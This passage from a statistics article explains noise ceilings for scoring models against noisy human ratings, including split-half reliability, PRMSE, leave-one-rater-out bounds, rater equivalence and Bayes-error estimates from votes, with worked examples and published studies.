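where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, the μs are their means and the σs are their standard deviations. The fraction equals 1 if the means and standard deviations match and is smaller otherwise. The ceiling on QWK is therefore also about the square root of reliability. A grader that returned the exact true scores would fall slightly short of it, because true scores vary less than ratings do. In the essay example, it would score 0.857 instead of 0.866 unless it stretched its predictions.

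Uto calculates three reference values for datasets with two ratings per essay, where the target is the mean or sum of the two:

- The theoretical ceiling is √ρ₂, where ρ₂ is the reliability of the two-rater mean.
- The human-like ceiling is √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ is the reliability of one rater. A model would score this much if its errors were as large as one rater's and independent of the raters' errors.
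- Human–human agreement is the QWK between the two raters. It is at most about ρ₁, and lower if one rater is stricter or uses a wider range of scores.

If two equally strict raters correlate at 0.60, the three values are 0.87, 0.67 and 0.60. Human–human agreement, which many essay-scoring researchers have used as the ceiling, is the lowest of the three. It falls further below the theoretical ceiling as raters become noisier.

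Uto tested the formulas on simulated scores for 1,000 essays, graded from 0 to 10. Uto simulated two raters by adding random errors to known true scores, and repeated the simulation 100 times at each of five noise levels. When the errors had a standard deviation of 1, the true scores had a QWK of 0.961 with the rounded two-rater mean, and the estimated ceiling was 0.972. When the standard deviation was 3, the figures were 0.797 and 0.806, while the two raters' agreement with each other was only 0.482. The estimated ceiling was never more than 0.011 too high, so rounding to whole grades had little effect on the estimate. The simulated errors were independent by design, so the simulation does not show whether real raters' errors are independent.

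Uto then calculated the same values for two public datasets. ASAP contains essays on eight prompts, and ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners, with separate scores for six traits such as grammar and vocabulary. Uto trained a grader based on BERT, a language model from 2018, and added published results for two stronger systems, NPCR and MTAA.

| Average QWK | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
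| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Human–human agreement | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| BERT-based grader | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger system | 0.817 (NPCR) | 0.685 (MTAA) |

On ELLIPSE, MTAA has reached 84% of the theoretical ceiling, so there is still room for improvement even though it is far above human–human agreement. On ASAP, NPCR has reached 88% of the ceiling. These percentages are approximate because NPCR's target scores differed slightly on most prompts and MTAA split the essays into training and test sets differently.

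The averages also leave out differences between prompts. The BERT-based grader scored above human–human agreement on the first ASAP prompt (0.803 versus 0.721) but below it on the third (0.647 versus 0.769). Uto concludes that current graders may already match a single human rater in many settings but still have considerable room to improve.

### Measuring error against true scores

Correlation ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall. In the weakened sentences that Kolling and colleagues used, the language models' scores averaged 1.58 and people's averaged 2.67, but this difference cost the models nothing in correlation. A measure called PRMSE, for proportional reduction in mean squared error, does penalise it. PRMSE is

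1 − (mean squared error against true scores) / (variance of true scores).

It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than giving every item the average score.

Nobody observes true scores, but random rater errors add a predictable amount to both the numerator and the denominator, so we can subtract it. In the essay example, the errors in the eight-rater mean have a variance of 1. If the model with a correlation of 0.70 has a mean squared error of 2.04 against those means, its mean squared error against the true scores is 2.04 − 1 = 1.04. The variance of the true scores is 4 − 1 = 3, so PRMSE is 1 − 1.04/3 = 0.65. Without the subtraction, we would get the ordinary R², 1 − 2.04/4 = 0.49. The square root of 0.65 is 0.81, the share of the ceiling that the model reached. The two methods agree here because the model's predictions have the right average and spread.

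In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (2020), Loukina, Madnani and colleagues tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated responses with known true scores. They simulated 200 raters in four groups, and the average correlation between two raters ranged from 0.40 in the noisiest group to 0.80 in the most consistent. They then scored one automated system against pairs of raters from each group. The system's predictions were the same each time, but its R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the raters. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80.

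They also ranked 25 systems, each scored against a different pair of raters. The ranking by PRMSE was consistent with the systems' true quality, but the rankings by correlation, QWK and R² mixed up good systems with mediocre ones. The ranking by "degradation", a common measure that subtracts the human–machine correlation from the human–human one, had the same problem and placed some nearly perfect systems below medium ones.

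PRMSE needs second ratings for only a random subset of responses, which is enough to estimate the rater errors. Loukina and colleagues found that the size of this subset matters, not its share of the data. They recommend at least 1,000 responses with two ratings, or about 500 if raters correlate above 0.65. With 100 responses and noisy raters, some estimates were around 1.6. A true PRMSE cannot exceed 1, so such a value suggests the subset is too small. The method also assumes that the size of rater errors does not depend on the item, and Loukina and colleagues leave open how well it works when some responses are harder to grade than others.

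### Common mistakes in the calculation

Leaving out a step makes the ceiling too low, which makes the model look better than it is. In the essay example, the model with a correlation of 0.70 could appear to reach anywhere from 81% to 117% of its ceiling.

| Value used as the ceiling | Formula | Ceiling | Model's apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ceiling | √(2r/(1 + r)) | 0.87 | 81% |
| No Spearman–Brown correction | √r | 0.77 | 90% |
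| No square root | 2r/(1 + r) | 0.75 | 93% |
| Neither | r | 0.60 | 117% |

The square root is easy to forget because reliability itself is often described as a limit. An appendix to *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* calls ICC(1,k) a "natural upper bound" on correlation, but its formula and figures correctly use the square root, as do Kolling and colleagues' text and calculations. With Kolling and colleagues' reliability of 0.74, a reader who followed the appendix's wording instead of its formula would conclude that the language models reached 93% of the ceiling instead of 81%.

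Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, left out both steps. They tested how well AI models predict the feelings that images evoke, and used the correlation between two halves of the raters as the ceiling. For arousal in a library of AI-generated images, that correlation was 0.69. The model with the best average across all rated feelings correlated at 0.39 with the human arousal ratings, which they reported as 56% of the ceiling.

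However, the model had to predict the mean of all the raters, not just half of them. The Spearman–Brown correction raises the reliability from 0.69 to 0.82. The square root of 0.82 gives a ceiling of 0.90, and the model reached only 43% of it. Nowicki and colleagues took the 0.69 from figures published with the library, and closely reproduced those figures with a method that, as they describe it, includes no correction. If the 0.69 was already corrected, the ceiling would be 0.83 and the model would have reached 47% of it.

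They made a similar mistake with an older set of photographs, for which they had only the mean, the standard deviation and the number of ratings for each image. They correctly estimated the reliability of the full mean, using a formula equivalent to the square of ρ-Perfect, but then converted it to the value for half the raters, 0.85. Reversing that conversion gives a reliability of 0.92 and a ceiling of 0.96, so the model's correlation of 0.58 is 60% of the ceiling instead of 68%.

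The correct ceiling strengthens their main conclusion about arousal, that noisy ratings do not fully explain the models' poor predictions. The mistake matters less for feelings on which raters agree closely, such as disgust, where the halves correlated at 0.98 and the correct ceiling is 0.995.

Nowicki and colleagues gave no ceiling for a third set of images because their copy contained only the means, but one can be calculated from a published reliability. *Characterization of the Nencki Affective Picture System by discrete emotional categories* reports a reliability of 0.93 for arousal after the Spearman–Brown correction. The ceiling is therefore 0.96, and the same model's correlation of 0.74 is 77% of it.

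Researchers don't always calculate a statistic the way its name suggests. *Affective Ratings of Pictures Related to Interpersonal Situations* reports an "intra-class correlation coefficient" of 0.977 for arousal, but describes it as the average correlation between random halves and mentions no correction. To derive a ceiling from a published reliability, readers need to know whether it applies to one rater, half the raters or all of them.

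### What breaks the method

The split-half method treats whatever the two halves have in common as true score, so it cannot detect errors that the raters share. Suppose all eight raters grade the essays in the same order and give an essay a lower grade if it follows a brilliant one. If this effect has a variance of 0.5 and the true scores have a variance of 2.5, the halves still correlate at 0.60 and the estimated ceiling is still 0.87. But a model that is given one essay at a time has no information about which essay came before it, so its real ceiling is √(2.5/4) = 0.79. Uto gives the same warning about shared biases. Showing the essays to each rater in a different random order would make this error independent across raters.

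A model can predict some shared biases from the item. If one examiner taught all eight raters to dislike long sentences, a model trained on their grades could learn that dislike and reach 0.87, but its predictions would be less accurate for raters with other training. If the whole rater population shared the dislike, it would be part of the true score rather than an error. Cumlin's test on four datasets cannot rule out shared errors either, because both halves of each dataset came from the same pool of raters.

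The two groups of ratings must also not overlap. Some researchers draw half the raters at random and correlate their means with the means of all the raters, including that half. If the separate halves correlate at r, this procedure gives √((1 + r)/2). In the essay example, that is 0.89 instead of 0.60, and even pure noise would give 0.71. Cumlin found that such a measure overstated reliability on all four datasets. On SOMOS, it gave 0.716, while separate halves correlated at 0.297.

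Finally, the ceiling depends on how much the items differ. If a researcher keeps only essays of similar quality, so that the variance of their true scores falls from 3 to 1, the raters' errors stay the same size, but reliability drops from 0.75 to 0.50 and the ceiling from 0.87 to 0.71. Adding a few blank or brilliant essays would raise both. In a dataset of speech recordings, Cumlin estimated a ceiling of 0.95 for all the clips and 0.82 for the clean ones, though raters may also have disagreed more about the clean clips. A ceiling from a full dataset therefore shouldn't be used to judge a model on a subset, and a ceiling from one set of essays may not hold for another.

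## Leave-one-rater-out bounds and comparison with a human rater

The split-half method estimates a ceiling on the correlation with mean ratings. Many evaluations instead score a predictor against one rater at a time, often by accuracy. For these evaluations, researchers can calculate lower and upper bounds on the ceiling. Nili and colleagues described both bounds in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, where the "raters" were people whose brain activity had been measured. The method works equally well for votes and ratings.

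### The procedure

Suppose that five raters choose between responses A and B on every pair.

1. Set one rater aside and find the majority answer of the other four on each pair, tossing a coin if they split 2–2.
2. Calculate how often this answer matches the choice of the rater who was set aside.
3. Do the same for each of the other raters and average the results. This is the lower bound.
4. Find the majority answer of all five raters, calculate how often it matches each rater's choice, and average the results. This is the upper bound.
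5. Score the model against the same raters on the same pairs, one rater at a time, and average.

Both bounds depend only on how the votes split. If all five raters agree, both bounds are 100%. If the split is 4–1, the method predicts the four correctly and the dissenter wrongly, so both are 80%. The bounds differ only on 3–2 splits. The upper bound is then 60%, because the majority of all five matches three of the raters. For the lower bound, setting aside one of those three leaves a 2–2 tie, and the coin is right half the time. Setting aside one of the other two leaves a 3–1 majority against that rater, so the prediction is wrong. The lower bound is therefore 1.5 out of 5, or 30%.

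In the invented dataset, five raters would on average split 5–0 on 400 pairs, 4–1 on 298 and 3–2 on 302. The bounds are

lower: 0.400 × 1 + 0.298 × 0.8 + 0.302 × 0.3 = 0.729,

upper: 0.400 × 1 + 0.298 × 0.8 + 0.302 × 0.6 = 0.820.

The true ceiling, 75.5%, lies between them.

With graded ratings, we replace the majority answer with the average rating and the match rate with a correlation. Before averaging, Nili and colleagues standardise each person's values for an ordinary correlation and convert them to ranks for a rank correlation. Without this step, another set of predictions may correlate better with the individual raters than the average does, so a model could beat the supposed upper bound.

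### Why the ceiling lies between the bounds

A predictor gives one answer per pair, and no answer can match more of the five raters than their majority answer does. The upper bound is therefore a strict limit on these votes for any predictor that gives everyone the same answer. It is higher than the true ceiling because the majority answer partly reflects the accident of who voted. On an evenly split pair, no predictor can expect to match a vote more than half the time, but five votes always have a majority, and on average it includes 69% of them. (For two-way choices, the upper bound is also one minus the plug-in estimate of the Bayes error, which treats the observed split as the vote share.)

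The lower bound avoids this problem because the rater who was set aside had no influence on the prediction. But it is too low, because four raters are a small sample and sometimes favour the unpopular answer. On a 75:25 pair, they do so 16% of the time, counting ties that a coin toss settles in favour of that answer.

| Vote share | Lower bound | True ceiling | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95:5 | 94.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
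| 75:25 | 67.2% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| 50:50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| All pairs | 72.9% | 75.5% | 82.0% |

The midpoint of the two bounds is not a good estimate of the ceiling. Here it would be 77.4%, about two points too high, because the evenly split pairs raise the upper bound a lot. If every pair were split 75:25, the midpoint would be 72.5%, or 2.5 points too low.

Adding raters narrows the gap between the bounds, because a larger panel identifies the popular answer more reliably and each rater's own vote affects the majority less.

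| Raters per pair | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 74.8% | 79.3% |
| 20 | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| 100 | 75.5% | 76.7% |

In this dataset, the lower bound is almost exact with 20 raters, while the upper bound is still more than a point too high with 100. On evenly split pairs, the upper bound's excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters, so halving it takes four times as many raters.

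A model that scores 74% against five raters is above the lower bound but 1.5 points below the ceiling. If a score is above the upper bound, either the analyst made a mistake, such as using different votes for the score and the bound, or the model gives different answers for different raters.

The lower bound is also an average over a sample, so it can exceed the true ceiling by chance. Like the split-half estimate, it can be systematically too high if raters share an influence that is missing from the model's input, such as a habit of choosing the response on the left when every rater sees the same layout.

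### The score and the bounds must use the same data

The essay example from the previous section shows how a mismatch can reverse a conclusion. True scores had a variance of 3, one rater's errors had a variance of 8, and eight raters graded every essay. The correlation between one rater and the mean of the other seven is

3 / √(11 × (3 + 8/7)) = 0.44,

and the correlation between one rater and the mean of all eight is √(4/11) = 0.60. The ceiling for predicting one rater is √(3/11) = 0.52, which lies between these bounds.

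The model in that example had a correlation of 0.70 with the eight-rater means, but the bounds are for single raters. Its average correlation with single raters is 0.42, which is below the lower bound. An analyst who compared 0.70 with the upper bound of 0.60 would wrongly conclude that the model had beaten every possible predictor.

Comparing a model's score with a ceiling computed on different items is similarly misleading. Suppose a reward model scores 80% on the 700 pairs in the invented dataset that have a popular answer. This is above the 75.5% ceiling for all 1,000 pairs, but the ceiling for those 700 pairs is 86.4%, so the model is more than six points below it.

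### Language models and sentence judgments

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) applied the procedure to real two-way choices. In the study, 100 native English speakers saw pairs of eight-word sentences and chose the sentence they would be more likely to encounter. Each of the ten groups of ten speakers saw its own set of pairs, with the left and right positions randomised. The lower bound was the accuracy of predicting each person's choice from the majority answer of the other nine in the group. For the upper bound, the majority included the person being predicted.

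They compared these bounds with nine language models, from simple counts of two-word sequences to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Each model's prediction was the sentence it assigned the higher probability.

On 90 pairs of sentences drawn at random from Reddit, no model, including the one based on two-word counts, scored significantly below the lower bound, and no model was significantly better than another. On average, two models ranked the same sentence higher in 84.5% of the pairs, so the test had little power to distinguish them.

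Golan and colleagues then searched for pairs of real sentences on which two models disagreed. On these pairs, six of the nine models scored significantly below the lower bound, while GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA did not. They also created artificial sentences by replacing words one at a time until two models gave opposite answers. When people chose between two artificial sentences, every model except GPT-2 scored significantly below the lower bound.

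GPT-2 did poorly at predicting people's choices between a real sentence and an altered version of it. In one set of pairs, GPT-2 gave the altered sentence at least as high a probability as the real one, while the model based on two-word counts gave it a much lower probability. People preferred the altered sentence in only 22 of 100 trials. Always predicting the real sentence would have been right in the other 78, so disagreement among the raters cannot explain GPT-2's low score.

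These results show that a model can reach the lower bound on one set of items without predicting human judgment well in general. A non-significant difference from the bound also doesn't show that a model has reached it, because the tests compared only ten groups and could miss a small gap. When Golan and colleagues used all the trials and took people's confidence into account, GPT-2 was also significantly below the lower bound.

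The ceiling probably also differed between types of pairs. At least nine of the ten people agreed on 52.2% of the random pairs but on only 36.6% of the real pairs chosen to divide the models. Since the upper bound is the average share of people on the larger side, it must be between 71% and 90% for the random pairs and between 65% and 87% for the real pairs. An analyst should therefore calculate separate bounds for each type.

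### Judgments of images and faces

*Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) had earlier used the same approach on images. Thirty people rated how likely each of 820 images was to contain each digit from 0 to 9. Most of the images were designed to make two image classifiers disagree. The average of the other 29 people's ratings correlated with each person's ratings significantly better than any of the nine classifiers did. A second experiment, with seven classifiers and photographs of objects, had the same result.

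In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) asked 864 people to rank pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. Twelve people judged each set of pairs, and the average ranking of eleven was used to predict the twelfth person's ranking. All six neural networks scored below the noise ceiling, and the gap was wider for faces designed to make the networks disagree.

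Guo and colleagues also guarded against overfitting when choosing which layer of each network would supply the predictions. For each person, they chose the layer that best predicted the other eleven people's rankings, then tested it on that person's rankings. Including the person's own rankings in the choice would have inflated the score in the same way that a rater's own vote inflates the upper bound.

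A model that scores between the bounds may still be wrong, and whether a wrong model scores that well can depend on the measure used. Nili and colleagues simulated noisy brain measurements for 12 people from a known true model. With one measure of rank correlation, Kendall's τ_A, the true model had the best score and was the only one inside the range. With another, Spearman's, two simplified models that only sorted the images into categories were also inside the range and scored significantly higher than the true model. They scored higher on Spearman's because they predicted many ties.

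### Why rater-rater agreement is not a ceiling

When a single rather than a panel of raters predicts the rater who was set aside, the accuracy is the agreement between two raters. This agreement is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling for predicting one rater, and the weakest in the series, although many researchers treat it as the limit for a model. In the invented dataset, it is 70.0%, compared with 72.9% when four raters make the prediction.

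Direct evidence also comes from real systems that exceeded rater-rater agreement. A 2017 study by Boguslav and Cohen, cited in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022), found 20 such systems in six papers, on tasks ranging from finding medical terms in clinical notes to detecting deception. Neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find evidence that agreement is a limit. One valid case is enough to show that models can exceed agreement, though the count does not show how often they do.

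This mistake can lead researchers to collect new data they may not need. According to Richie and colleagues, SimLex-999, a set of human ratings of how similar words are, was collected partly because models had reached the level of agreement between raters on older sets. If researchers had recognised that this agreement is only a weak lower bound on the noise ceiling, they might have kept using the older ratings.

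Richie and colleagues ran simulations to find out when a model exceeds agreement. In the first, each item was a number x drawn from a standard normal distribution, and two simulated raters independently labelled it positive with probability

1 / (1 + e^−x).

Both raters labelled the same 100 test items, and each labelled a different 500 of the 1,000 training items. A logistic regression trained on the training labels then predicted the test labels. Richie and colleagues repeated this 100 times.

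The performance measure was F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive items found. The model's average F1 against the raters was 0.67, while the raters' F1 against each other was 0.58. On Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, the model scored about 0.35 and the raters 0.16.

The model scored higher than the raters because it always gave the more probable label, while each rater sometimes gave the other one. The simulation specifies every probability, so we can calculate the ceiling. A perfect predictor would match one rater 67.5% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.35. The trained model's kappa was practically at this ceiling and about twice the raters' kappa.

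### When a model falls short of agreement

The second set of simulations made the task harder in four ways:

- The two raters had different thresholds for giving a positive label.
- The raters were more consistent, so they agreed more often.
- The raters used a second piece of information that the model did not have.
- The model chose its answers at random according to its estimated probabilities, instead of always giving the more probable label.

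Richie and colleagues tested 54 combinations of these settings, 400 times each. The model's average F1 was higher than the raters' in 46 of them. In seven of the eight exceptions, the model answered at random, which removed its main advantage. In the eighth, it always gave the more probable label, but it lacked an important piece of information, and the raters were highly consistent and had identical thresholds.

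Richie and colleagues deliberately chose a range of missing information in which either side could win, so these 46 wins do not mean that models exceed agreement 85% of the time in practice. A model that lacked more information would lose more often. Richie and colleagues suggest that older language models fell short of agreement because they missed much of what raters took into account, which made agreement look like a limit.

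Differences between the raters' thresholds increased the model's lead. If one rater is strict and the other lenient, a model trained on both learns a threshold in between, so it is closer to each rater than they are to each other. The model also did better than the human rater in a fairly realistic case, with a kappa of 0.61 between raters, slightly different thresholds and a little missing information.

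Low agreement between raters does predict a low model score. In the first simulation, the correlation between the raters' F1 and the model's F1 was 0.48 across the 100 repetitions. The settings were the same in every repetition, so this correlation came from chance differences between test sets. When the raters happened to give the more probable label unusually often, they matched both each other and the model more often.

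Low agreement also limits the ceiling. If two raters agree on 55% of two-way choices, the ceiling for predicting one rater is at most (1 + √0.1)/2, or 66%, by the formula for the ceiling's range. The ceiling for predicting a panel's majority label can be higher.

### Comparing a model with one rater

The human-level benchmark is one typical rater's score against the other raters. It is useful when a model might replace a person, but the comparison is fair only if the model and the rater are scored against the same labels, and those labels exclude the rater's own vote.

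| Label to match in the invented dataset | Typical rater | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One other rater | 70.0% | 75.5% |
| Majority of the other four raters | 72.9% | 80.0% |
| Majority of all five, including the rater | 82.0% | 81.8% |

The first two rows are fair comparisons, and a good model can beat the typical rater in both. In the third row, the rater's own vote helped choose the label, which raises the rater's score so much that even the best possible predictor scores slightly lower. A developer who used 82.0% as the human benchmark could wrongly conclude that no model can match a person on this task. When the rater's vote is left out, the best possible predictor is about seven points ahead.

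The human-level benchmark of 72.9% equals the earlier lower bound because both measure how often one person's answer matches the majority answer of four others. This rate is a lower bound on the ceiling for predicting one rater. When the target is the majority of four, it is the score of a typical person, and the ceiling is 80.0%. Uto's human-like ceiling for essay scores is also a human-level benchmark, so a model can exceed it.

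A model that beats the typical rater may still be worse than the best rater, or worse than people on some kinds of item. Resnick and colleagues describe a grader that is more accurate than a panel of people overall but less accurate on the work of male or female students. They recommend separate comparisons if such differences matter.

### Rater equivalence

Organisations often rely on the pooled answer of several people, so beating one rater may be too easy a test for a model. Resnick and colleagues therefore define a model's rater equivalence as the size of the smallest panel whose pooled answers have a higher expected score than the model.

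To find it, they simulate panels of different sizes by drawing from the labels available for each item. They pool each panel's labels, score the result against the evaluation raters, and plot the average score against the size of the panel. They call this plot a power curve. In the invented dataset, with majority voting and accuracy against one further rater, it has these values:

| Raters in the panel | Expected accuracy |
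|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 72.9% |
| 5 | 73.9% |
| 7 | 74.4% |
| 9 | 74.8% |
| Without limit | 75.5% |

(A panel with an even number of raters does no better than one with a rater fewer, because a coin toss decides its ties.)

A reward model with 72% accuracy beats one rater but loses to a panel of three, so its rater equivalence is three. At 74%, the model beats a panel of five but loses to a panel of seven, so two more points of accuracy raise its rater equivalence by four. At 75.5%, no panel of any size beats the model, so it has no finite rater equivalence. Near the ceiling, a small error in measured accuracy can change the rater equivalence by many raters.

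Rater equivalence can be a fraction if it is linearly interpolated between two points. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, a model scores just below a two-person panel, so its rater equivalence is 1.96.

The rule for pooling the labels also matters, because a poor one lowers the panels' scores. It then takes more people to beat the model, which makes the model look better than it is. This distortion is greatest when predictions are probabilities. Suppose that A and B are equally often the popular answer in the invented dataset. If three raters all choose A, a fourth will choose A only 84% of the time, because some of these pairs are contested and the first three agreed by luck. After a 2–1 vote for A, the figure is 60%. A rule that used the raw vote shares would forecast 100% and 67%.

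Cross-entropy, a common score for probabilities, is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer. A wrong forecast of 100% receives an infinite penalty, so panels that used raw shares would score worse than almost any cautious model. To prevent this, Resnick and colleagues developed the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner, which calculates the probability of the next label from the labels seen so far, as in the 84% and 60% above. They prove that no other way of combining the labels has a better expected cross-entropy.

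The people in the panel can come from a different population than the people who supply the evaluation labels. For example, to decide whether software should replace peer grading in a course, one could score both the software and panels of students against the professor's grades. The rater equivalence would then be a number of students, and it could be large simply because students and professors look for different things in an essay.

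## Choices between options: estimating the Bayes error from votes

With five votes per pair in the invented dataset, the leave-one-rater-out method places the ceiling between 72.9% and 82.0%. For choices between options, researchers can also estimate the ceiling directly, as one minus the Bayes error. This is easy to calculate if we know the true vote shares, but most datasets have only a few votes per item.

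### From vote shares to the Bayes error

If a fraction p of the rater population would choose A over B on some pair, a predictor that answers A is wrong with probability 1 − p, and one that answers B is wrong with probability p. Choosing randomly between the two answers can't lower the error further, so the lowest possible error on the pair is min(p, 1 − p), the smaller vote share. The Bayes error is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over all pairs.

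Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, use this formula directly as an estimator. They take a sample of n items, find the smaller vote share of each, and average. If the vote shares are exact, the estimate is right on average, and with probability at least 1 − δ it is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (8n))

of the true Bayes error. For 1,000 pairs and a probability of 95%, that is 2.1 percentage points.

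The estimator needs neither a trained model nor the items themselves. For example, a hospital could estimate the lowest possible error of a yes-or-no diagnosis from its doctors' stated probabilities, without storing any patient records. In simulations by Ishida and colleagues, the estimate was fairly accurate with few items, while a neural network needed far more items before its error approached the same value. However, the estimator had the exact probabilities in these simulations, while the network usually had only one label per item.

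### Why a few votes make the ceiling look too high

With real raters, the obvious substitute for the vote share is the observed split, which gives the plug-in estimate. If two of three raters choose A, the analyst treats the vote share as two thirds. A pair with a 3–0 split then adds nothing to the estimated Bayes error, and a pair with a 2–1 split adds one third. A 2–1 split in either direction has probability 3p(1 − p), so the expected contribution of a pair is

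3p(1 − p) × 1/3 = p(1 − p).

This is the smaller vote share multiplied by the larger one, so it is too low unless raters are unanimous.

| Vote share | True lowest error | Expected estimate, three votes | Expected estimate, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95:5 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 75:25 | 25.0% | 18.8% | 22.3% |
| 50:50 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 31.3% |
| All pairs | 24.5% | 15.0% | 18.0% |
| Implied ceiling | 75.5% | 85.0% | 82.0% |

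The problem is worst on pairs where opinion is evenly split. Three votes cannot split evenly, so one answer always looks more popular than it is. Errors in the two directions do not cancel, because the minority share is one third whether an answer gets one of the three votes or two. With a single vote per pair, the minority share is always zero, so the estimated ceiling is 100%.

Collecting more pairs does not bring the estimate closer to the true ceiling. With three votes on each of a million pairs, the estimate would settle at 85.0%. With 1,000 pairs, a 95% confidence interval would extend only about one point on either side of 85.0%, still far from the true ceiling.

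The plug-in estimate always gives the same ceiling as the upper leave-one-rater-out bound. If k of m raters choose A, the fraction who disagree with the majority is min(k/m, 1 − k/m), which is the pair's plug-in error.

Ishida and colleagues show that the bias disappears if the analyst knows the popular answer for each pair and averages the observed share of votes for the other answer. One vote per pair is enough, because this average is the observed error rate of the best possible predictor, which is wrong on 24.5% of votes on average. Outside simulations, the popular answer is usually unknown. Guessing it from the same votes gives the plug-in estimate again, and guessing it from other raters' votes gives the lower leave-one-rater-out bound.

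### How the bias shrinks with more votes

Ushio and colleagues prove that, for an item with vote share p and m votes, the plug-in error is too low by at most the smaller of

p(1 − p) / (m|2p − 1|) and √(π / (2m)).

On clear items the limit is the first expression, which is proportional to 1/m, so ten times as many votes reduce the limit to a tenth. Near 50:50 that expression grows without bound and the square root applies instead, so ten times as many votes reduce the limit only to about a third.

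These limits are well above the actual biases. With five votes, the limit is 1.1 points on a 95:5 pair, where the actual bias is 0.02 points. It is 7.5 points on a 75:25 pair, where the bias is 2.7, and 56 points on an evenly split pair, where the bias is 18.8. But the limits correctly show that the bias is largest on evenly split pairs, which account for 5.6 of the 6.5 points by which five votes overstate the ceiling in the invented dataset. With 20 votes, the bias is only 0.05 points on a 75:25 pair but still 8.8 points on an evenly split pair.

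Ushio and colleagues also simulated sets of 2,000 items with m votes per item, where m ranged from 10 to 1,000. When every item was evenly split, the bias fell roughly in proportion to 1/√m. When the items came from two partly overlapping groups, so that most were fairly clear, it fell almost in proportion to 1/m.

An analyst who does not know the vote shares cannot calculate these limits, so Ushio and colleagues derive another that needs only the number of votes and the error rate of an existing model. This limit works well when the model is almost always right. For a two-way version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they assume 50 votes per image and a model with an error of 0.05%. The bias is then at most 0.28 points, whereas the earlier limit from Ishida and colleagues was 55.7 points. The new limit is much less useful for contested choices. If the best reward model on the invented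 dataset had an error of 26%, the limit with 50 votes would be about 14 points, although the actual bias would be 1.7 points.

### Bounds from rater-rater agreement

Rater-rater agreement does not have this bias. Two votes per pair are enough to estimate it correctly on average, because the analyst simply counts how often they match. As the formula for the ceiling's range showed, agreement of A puts the ceiling for a two-way choice between

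A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

For the invented dataset, agreement of 70.0% gives a range of 70.0% to 81.6%.

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published an equivalent result in 1967 about nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each new item the label of the most similar item in the training data. With unlimited data, the most similar item is practically identical to the new one, so its label is like a second rater's vote on the same item. The method is then wrong as often as two raters disagree.

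Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, state the result for any number of options C. If R is the error rate of the nearest-neighbour method with unlimited data, then

R ≥ Bayes error ≥ R / (1 + √(1 − CR/(C − 1))).

With two options and R = 1 − A, this is the range above. Unlimited data are not needed, because two raters who judge the same item are an ideal pair of neighbours.

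The ceiling is at the low end of the range, 70.0%, if raters are unanimous on about 40% of pairs and evenly split on the other 60%. It is at the high end, 81.6%, if raters split 81.6% to 18.4% on every pair.

A third vote per pair cannot distinguish between these datasets. In a response pair, it is arbitrary which response we call A, so the votes can only split 3–0 or 2–1. The expected proportion of 2–1 splits is 3(1 − A)/2, or 45.1% here, whatever mixture of pairs produced the agreement. The third vote makes the estimate of agreement steadier but adds no other information about the ceiling. (If the options have fixed meanings, such as "toxic" and "harmless", the direction of the 2–1 splits can help a little.)

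Four votes per pair can distinguish the datasets, because four votes can also split 2–2. Such splits would make up 22.5% of pairs in the dataset with the 70.0% ceiling, 13.5% in the one with the 81.6% ceiling and 18.1% in the invented dataset. If we know how often each split occurs, we can calculate the lowest and highest ceilings consistent with those frequencies.

| Votes per pair | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
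|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 70.0% | 81.6% |
| 4 or 5 | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| 6 or 7 | 74.6% | 77.8% |

The fifth and seventh votes, like the third, only make the frequencies steadier. The table assumes enough pairs to measure the frequencies exactly, so the ranges from 1,000 real pairs would be somewhat wider.

### Fitting a distribution of vote shares

To get a single number from a few votes, an analyst has to assume something about how vote shares vary between items. A common choice is the beta distribution, which can describe vote shares that cluster near 50%, spread out evenly or pile up near 0% and 100%. Under that assumption, the number of votes for A follows a beta-binomial distribution, which the analyst can fit to the observed splits.

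When A and B are interchangeable, the beta distribution has a single parameter, a. Small values mean that most pairs are clear, and large values mean that most are contested. The analyst can calculate a from agreement, and the ceiling from a:

a = (1 − A) / (2A − 1),

ceiling = 1/2 + Γ(a + 1/2) / (2√π Γ(a + 1)).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions and is available in any spreadsheet. In the invented dataset, a is 0.75 and the estimated ceiling is 77.8%. The plug-in estimate from three votes per pair was 85.0%, so this method removes most of the bias.

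*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* gives the matching formula for a single item whose votes we have seen. Add a to the number of votes for A to get x, and add a to the number of votes for B to get y. Let μ be x/(x + y), and let I(x, y) be the probability that a beta variable with parameters x and y is below one half. The expected value of the smaller vote share is then

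μ I(x + 1, y) + (1 − μ)(1 − I(x, y + 1)).

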